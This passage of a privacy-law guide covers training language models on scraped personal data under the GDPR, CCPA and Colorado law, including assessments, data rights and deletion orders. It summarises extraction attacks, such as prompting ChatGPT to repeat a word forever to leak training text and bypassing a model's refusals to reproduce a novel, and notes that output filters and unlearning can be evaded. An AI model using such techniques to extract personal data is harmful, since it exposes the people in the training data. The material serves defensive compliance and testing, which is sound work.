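A model can leak training data it has memorised even when the files are secure. In an extraction attack, somebody prompts a model until it reproduces passages from its training data. A membership inference attack only tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. The result reveals little if the model was trained on the open web, but if it was trained only on a clinic's letters, the result reveals that somebody was a patient.

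Subramani, Ghate and Diab tested how often models repeat personal details from their training data. They prompted models trained on the Pile with the text that came before each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which they had checked by hand. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, or about 66. The smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Longer training also increased the rate.

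The experiment favours an attacker in one way, because it supplies the preceding text, and someone who has that text often has the rest of the page too. But it used only each model's most likely answer, while an attacker can query a model thousands of times.

Attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model without access to the dataset. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of which the researchers matched to web pages. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a chat assistant, and in ordinary use it had seemed to memorise very little, so a developer that tests only ordinary questions could badly underestimate the leakage.

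Membership inference has proved much harder. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many models of up to one billion parameters, each on a different selection of web text, to compare a model's output for a passage with the outputs of models that had and had not been trained on it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. An outsider without the resources to train comparison models would usually do worse.

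### What the defences achieve

Deduplication helps only modestly with minimisation but much more with reducing memorisation. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage appearing ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once. Removing nine of the ten copies therefore reduces the risk to that passage by far more than nine tenths. Deduplication does not protect someone whose address appears only once, since a large model can memorise some passages after a single exposure.

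Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Suppose D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, M is the training procedure and S is any set of models it might produce. Training is differentially private if, whichever datasets and set one picks,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a tighter limit on the difference one record can make, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for that limit to fail. Developers usually set the limit by capping the effect of each record at every training step and then adding random noise.

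In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start using differential privacy, with ε of at most 2. Leaving δ aside, access to the model can raise an attacker's odds that a given record was in the training data by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who began with a 1% estimate could reach at most 7%, and one who began at 50% could reach at most 88%. Google also prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training data and detected no case in which it reproduced the next 50 tokens.

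The guarantee had two large drawbacks. Google estimated that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, which few customers would buy. The guarantee also protected each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. If 30 sequences repeat the same fact about a councillor, the ε for that fact is 30 times larger and the formal guarantee becomes meaningless. Differential privacy is more practical when a developer fine-tunes an existing model on a small sensitive dataset, such as the debt forum's posts, and can group the records by author.

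Output filters are the easiest defence to add, but they check only the text a model is about to show. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every verbatim copy of training text, and found that a model could still output that text with small changes, such as different spacing or capital letters.

Commercial safeguards also vary widely by developer. In research published in January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and repeatedly asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, without the researchers trying to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its refusals, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. The web holds many copies of the novel, so these figures don't indicate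 how often a model would repeat a patient's post. A developer that publishes its model's parameters loses the protection of its output filter, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

### What regulators expect a developer to test

The European Data Protection Board's draft on scraping requires tests against current privacy attacks for its search-engine reasoning about sensitive data to apply. The board's 2024 opinion on AI models lists the attacks that developers should test against if they claim their model is anonymous, including membership inference, extraction and reconstruction of training data. Neither document sets a threshold for passing these tests.

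The Texas company could begin by inserting 1,000 made-up phone numbers, known as canaries, into separate pages of the training data, each appearing once. After training, it prompts the model with the text before each number. If the model completes none of them, the company can be about 95% confident that the true completion rate is below 0.3%, or at most 60 of the 20,000 pages whose real numbers the filter missed. This estimate holds only if the invented numbers resemble the real ones and the real ones also appear once, so the company should plant a second group that appears ten times. It should also repeat the test with attacks like the one on ChatGPT, and keep the results.

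If the model fails the test, the company can remove the duplicates that caused the failures and retrain it, or add a filter. A filter alone is a poor fix if an attacker can easily get around it.

### Whether the US duties cover a model's answers

A chatbot that tells a customer a stranger's phone number has disclosed personal data without a break-in. In Colorado, the question is whether the customer made an "unauthorized acquisition", since the customer had permission to use the chatbot but not to obtain that number. An extraction attack that breaches the terms of use fits the statute's wording much better than an innocent question does. Rule 6.09's reference to unlawful use gives the attorney general a broader argument, but no Colorado court is known to have considered it.

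California's wording is more favourable to a regulator, because the security duty covers unauthorised disclosure and applies to models as well as files. Individuals may also be able to sue without a hack. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), a federal court in California refused to dismiss such a claim against a bank accused of letting trackers on its website pass customers' information to other companies. A claimant could argue by analogy that a model disclosed her details because the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions. The disclosure would still have to include one of the listed kinds of data, so she could have a claim if the model repeated her name with her social security number, but not if it repeated only her address.

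## Recording the assessment, buying datasets and answering requests

All three laws require a written assessment for risky processing. A regulator that asks how a company tested its filters and model will want to see documents. The company will need the same records when it buys or sells a dataset, and when somebody asks it to delete a post.

### The three assessments

This document is called a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, a risk assessment in California and a data protection assessment in Colorado. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) compares all three, and most entries in the table come from its chart.

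| | GDPR | CCPA | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing likely to cause a high risk; the listed cases are examples | Six listed activities and no others | Heightened risk of harm; the listed cases, such as selling data or processing sensitive data, are examples |
| Contents | Description and purposes; necessity and proportionality; risks; measures against them | Nine items, including the purpose, minimum data needed, sources, retention, number of people, safeguards and approver | Thirteen items, including people's expectations and how the benefits outweigh the risks |
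| Deadline | Before processing starts | Before processing starts; 31 December 2027 for activities that began before 2026 | Before processing starts, for activities since 1 July 2023 |
| Updates | When the risk changes | Within 45 days of a material change; a review every three years | When the risk changes materially; yearly for some profiling |
| Retention | No fixed period | While processing lasts or five years from completion, whichever is later | While processing lasts and three years afterwards |
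| Who may see it | The data protection authority; publication is voluntary | The agency and attorney general, within 30 days of asking | The attorney general, within 30 days of asking; closed to public-records requests |

A web crawl to train a generative model will nearly always need an impact assessment under the GDPR. European guidelines recommend one when processing meets two of nine criteria. The example dataset meets at least four, because it is large, contains highly personal material, includes children's data and is used for a new technology. If the company cannot reduce a high risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to reply, and six more in complex cases.

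A developer bound by the Colorado Privacy Act needs an assessment if it sells personal data or holds sensitive data. The act also requires consent for sensitive data, so an accurate assessment of a crawl that collects strangers' diagnoses without their consent would record a breach. It is better to do the assessment before the crawl, so that the developer finds the problem before the attorney general does.

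Colorado also has the strictest requirement for the outcome of an assessment, since the controller must show that the benefits outweigh the risks that remain after safeguards. Drafts of California's regulations would have forbidden processing that failed this test. The final version says only that restricting or prohibiting such processing is the "goal" of an assessment.

### When training triggers an assessment in California

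Regulation 7150 covers training for face recognition and similar technologies. It covers other training only if the business intends the system to make significant decisions about people without human involvement, on matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. The rule normally doesn't cover a model that drafts and translates text. The CPPA said it had dropped generative models from the draft to simplify implementation "at this time", so it could add them back later.

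A text model can still come under the rule because of how its customers use it. The rule treats permitting a use as intending it, so a developer whose terms let employers reject job applicants automatically would probably have to assess the training. Banning such uses in the terms is therefore worthwhile if the developer enforces the ban. Francis and Gluck add that "training" includes later retraining and fine-tuning.

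The other triggers in regulation 7150 apply regardless of what the model does. A developer needs an assessment if it sells its crawl or processes sensitive personal information. On its face, the sensitive-data trigger would cover most large crawls, since most contain posts about other people's religion or health. The developer's best argument against needing an assessment for that data is the exception in section 1798.121(d) for businesses that do not use the information to infer anything about people. But regulation 7150 does not repeat that exception, so a cautious developer would write the assessment.

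Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) lists nine items that the written report must contain. The agency describes a narrower requirement, under which a business must identify the benefits of the processing and the harm to people's privacy but need not document either in the report. A regulator that demands the report could therefore receive the safeguards and the decision without the weighing of benefits against harms that connects them. A company should still record this weighing, because it would struggle to reconstruct it two years later.

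Businesses must also send the California Privacy Protection Agency a yearly summary, and the first is due by 1 April 2028. The summary gives the number of assessments and the categories of data they covered, and an executive must certify it under penalty of perjury. The agency will learn from it which companies are training face recognition, for example, but not what risks they found.

### An outline for the example dataset

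If the Texas company scraped the pages itself, it must do only the GDPR assessment. But California and Colorado accept an assessment written for another law if it contains everything they require, or if the company adds what is missing. The outline below therefore includes several items from the two states' lists, such as the number of people whose data is used and the names of those who approved the assessment.

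| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a model that answers questions, drafts, summarises and translates text, and describes pictures, for sale in the US and the EU |
| Data | 10 million pages of news, general forums and photographs; names, usernames, posts and blurred faces |
| People | Up to 8 million: staff counted 4,000 identifiable people on 5,000 sampled pages, and some people appear on several pages |
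| Sources | Searchable list of sites, with the date of each copy |
| Lawful ground | Legitimate interest; the three tests are in an annex |
| Necessity | Results from small models trained with and without each kind of source |
| Left out | People-search directory, patients' forum, school and children's sites, pages behind a login, sites that block crawlers |
| Remaining risks | About 20,000 pages with a phone number and 5,000 that mention someone's health; the model may repeat a private detail; a reader may recognise a forum member from a story |
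| Safeguards | Filters tested on samples; duplicates removed; opt-out list opened three months before the crawl; extraction tests before release |
| Retention | Raw crawl until the filter tests are complete; cleaned dataset until six months after the model's release |
| Decision | Train, but release the model only if it completes none of the 1,000 invented phone numbers that each appear once |
| Approval | Names, positions and date; advice of the data protection officer, if there is one; date of next review |

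The entry on remaining risks will attract the most questions. An assessment that reported no remaining risk would be much less credible, because no filter finds everything. The decision entry also matters because it commits the company to a result before anyone has spent money on training and wants to release the model.

One assessment can cover several similar operations. ANA (2024), an advertisers' association, reprints an example from Colorado's rules in which a chain of shops uses one assessment for a birthday mailing and a November mailing to children, because the chain collects the same data in the same way for the same purpose. By analogy, the company could repeat its crawl each year under one assessment, but it would need to update the assessment if it added a social network or voice recordings.

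### Checking a dataset that someone else scraped

A developer that buys or downloads a finished crawl cannot write its own assessment without facts that only the scraper has. The most useful of these facts is the list of sources. If a seller offered the Texas company the original 10-million-page crawl, a count of pages by website would quickly show that one people-search directory supplied a tenth of it. The company could ask the seller to remove the directory before delivery, which might also keep the company below the CCPA's threshold.

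If the seller has no list of sources, the buyer can rebuild one from the page addresses in the dataset. If the addresses are missing too, the buyer should refuse the dataset, because it could not tell people where their data came from, as Article 14 of the GDPR requires, or find a page that somebody wants removed.

Collection dates matter for accuracy, a separate principle of the GDPR. A crawl from 2021 may describe a man as a murder suspect although a court acquitted him in 2023. The European Data Protection Board recommends recording when each item was scraped and spot-checking samples for factual errors before training. It also prefers official, maintained sources to outdated aggregators. This advice is hard to follow exactly for a general model, since forum posts are full of mistakes and the developer wants them for their style. It matters more for pages that accuse named people of wrongdoing.

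The buyer of a scraped dataset should ask which lawful ground the scraper relied on and read its assessment. A university may have collected posts for research under conditions that a commercial buyer cannot meet. The buyer should also ask what the scraper left out and how it measured its filters. A claim to have removed personal data means little without a miss rate, and the buyer can check the claim by reading a sample before taking the rest. If the scraper has received objections, the buyer needs to know which pages they concern so that it doesn't train on those pages.

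The contract should then require the seller to:

- confirm the sources, dates and exclusions in writing;
- pass on later deletions and objections;
- withdraw or replace the dataset if a regulator finds the collection unlawful;
- accept the terms that the CCPA prescribes for a sale, where it applies.

Under California's regulation 7053, a third party needs a compliant contract to use personal information that a business has made available to it, so a buyer has its own reason to insist on one. A seller's promises can help the buyer recover money, but they do not prevent a regulator from fining the buyer. Free datasets seldom come with any promises. Anyone who downloads one should at least look for a newer version, because the curators may have removed illegal material, as LAION did in 2024.

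### Using a model that somebody trained unlawfully

Many companies use another developer's model without handling a dataset themselves. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, they must also ask how the model was made. EDPB slides (2025) set out the opinion's three scenarios, all of which begin with a developer that processed personal data unlawfully.

In the first scenario, the model retains personal data and the same developer later uses it. Regulators have to decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects the later use. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) explains that the training need not affect the later use if the two have separate purposes. Unlawful training may count against a developer that relies on legitimate interest for the later use. For instance, if the Texas company had trained on the patients'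 forum, a regulator weighing the company's interest in running its chatbot against the patients' interests could take into account that the patients never expected the training.

In the second scenario, a different company uses the model and must carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. According to Orrick's *EDBP Opinion on AI Models and Personal Data Has Implications* (2025), regulators should expect the company to have investigated the source of the training data and whether the model results from an infringement. A court's or regulator's finding of infringement is the clearest warning, and the company cannot plausibly claim to have missed it.

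The depth of the check can vary with the risk. A shop in Seville that uses the Texas company's model to answer questions about opening hours could reasonably read the developer's published source list, search for decisions against the developer and file the results. A hospital that wants to fine-tune the model on patients' letters should ask for the impact assessment and the extraction tests. Neither can inspect the training data, so meeting the duty depends heavily on what developers publish. The summaries of training data required by the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 are a sensible place to start.

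In the third scenario, the developer anonymises the model before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model, and the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. If a user types in personal data, the GDPR applies only to that new processing.

In the third scenario, a developer that scraped data unlawfully can anonymise the model and sell it freely, but only if it can show that the model meets the EDPB's strict test for anonymity. Even then, a regulator can punish the unlawful training. Few developers of large models could show today that their models meet the test, so most of their customers should assume that they are in the second scenario.

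### Objecting before training

Requests are easiest to honour before training. When someone objects under Article 21 of the GDPR, Article 18 lets them insist that the company stop using their data while it considers whether it has compelling grounds to continue. The company should therefore keep the disputed data out of any training run during that time. If it has no such grounds, it must erase the data.

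A suppression list records the accounts and pages that the crawler must skip, so that an objection also covers later data collection. The company checks each address against the list before copying a page, searches its stored dataset for listed material, and checks each new crawl or purchase in the same way. Each entry needs both a website and a username, because different people may use the same username on different sites. The company can store a code computed from the two, so that the list isn't a readable register of people who objected.

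Requests that arrive during training are harder to handle because a company cannot remove one post from a half-finished run. It can reduce the problem by announcing a closing date for the dataset and handling every request received by then before training starts.

Many people will struggle to show that a post is theirs. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that does not need to identify anyone does not have to collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. The rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies enough information to identify their data. Article 11 does not suspend the right to object in Article 21, but a company may refuse an objection if it shows that it cannot identify the person.

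If the Texas company has replaced all usernames in its dataset and has not kept the key, it cannot search by username when a forum member writes "please delete everything by sadie_k". It can find her posts if she sends their addresses, and she can show that the account is hers by adding an agreed word to her profile. Pseudonymising the dataset protects her if the data is stolen but makes her rights harder to use, so the company's form should ask for page addresses from the start.

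### The rights compared

| Question | GDPR | CCPA | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see and correct their data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can they have it deleted? | Yes, for example after a successful objection or unlawful processing | Yes; SB 923 extends this to data collected from other sources | Yes, whatever the source |
| How long may a reply take? | One month, plus two for complex requests | 45 days, plus 45 | 45 days, plus 45 |
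| What falls outside these rights? | Data that the controller cannot link to the person | Publicly available information | Publicly available information, and pseudonymised data whose key the controller keeps separately and securely |

The exclusion for publicly available information limits people's rights under the CCPA and the Colorado Privacy Act far more than Article 11 limits their rights under the GDPR, because the exclusion covers most of what people openly post about themselves.

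Under the Delete Act, Californians can send a single deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website, a tool that Europe lacks. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days. A request could remove a person's details from the next crawl that a broker sells, though this duty, too, excludes publicly available information.

### Deleting data after training

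After training, deleting a post from the dataset does not change the model. The developer can filter the model's answers immediately and leave the post out when it next retrains.

Retraining is the only method certain to remove a post's influence from a model, but it costs too much to do for every request. A company that trains a new version every year can collect requests and apply them all at once. It should explain this to the people who make them, since someone who reads "we have deleted your data" will assume that the data no longer affects the model.

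Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a form of retraining that takes less computation in 2021. The developer splits the dataset into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If there are 20 parts, deleting one post means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. The benefit shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because 20 requests scattered at random would affect about 13 of the 20 models. Each model also learns from much less text, which is a serious drawback for language models.

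Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence without fully retraining the model. A common method trains the finished model a little further to make it worse at predicting the unwanted passage, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. Afterwards the model usually stops reproducing the passage, but it may still contain the information.

In tests published in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues applied unlearning methods to models that had learned news articles and the Harry Potter books. When the methods were designed to preserve general abilities, the models kept on average 21% of what the researchers had tried to remove. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the models' parameters, which people routinely do to save memory when running models on small computers. The unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding undid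 much of it.

Zora Che and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. When Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left texts about biological threats out of the training data, their models resisted 10,000 steps of training on such material. Both experiments concerned dangerous knowledge spread over many documents, so they are an imperfect guide to one woman's forum post, which a model may barely have memorised. They still suggest that removing data before training works much better than trying to remove it later.

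Unlearning is more useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because customers cannot round or retrain parameters they never receive. Even then, it should supplement a filter, not replace it. The EDPB's draft of July 2026 takes a similar view, treating unlearning as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if technical progress allows algorithms to guarantee deletion. The methods tested in 2025 did not guarantee deletion.

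### What regulators can order

A European data protection authority can fine a developer, restrict its processing or order it to erase data. For a model built on unlawful processing, CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists erasing part or all of the dataset and retraining the model among the possible orders. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a law firm's article, adds deletion of the model itself. An authority can order deletion on its own initiative, without waiting for a complaint (Velli, 2024). Any order must be proportionate, so a developer that can isolate the unlawful pages and retrain without them has a good argument against having to delete the whole dataset or the model.

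Authorities in Italy, Greece and France have used these powers to order Clearview to delete the data it held on people in their countries, though the company is not known to have complied. Ireland's authority took X to court in August 2024 over the training of Grok, and X agreed not to use EU users' public posts collected between 7 May and 1 August that year. No European authority is publicly known to have ordered a developer to delete a generative model.

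Regulators elsewhere have gone further and ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures, a year before its similar order against WW. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model built on the data of another payment company's customers. These models were much smaller and cheaper to replace than a general language model, and the American orders were based on federal law.

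Neither the CCPA nor the Colorado act mentions deleting a model. Courts can issue injunctions under both, and Colorado's consumer protection statute also allows orders that prevent unjust enrichment, which could plausibly cover a model built on unlawful data. No regulator in either state is known to have asked a court to order a model deleted.

An order to delete a model works only on copies that the developer controls. If the developer has published the parameters, everyone who downloaded them still has a working model.
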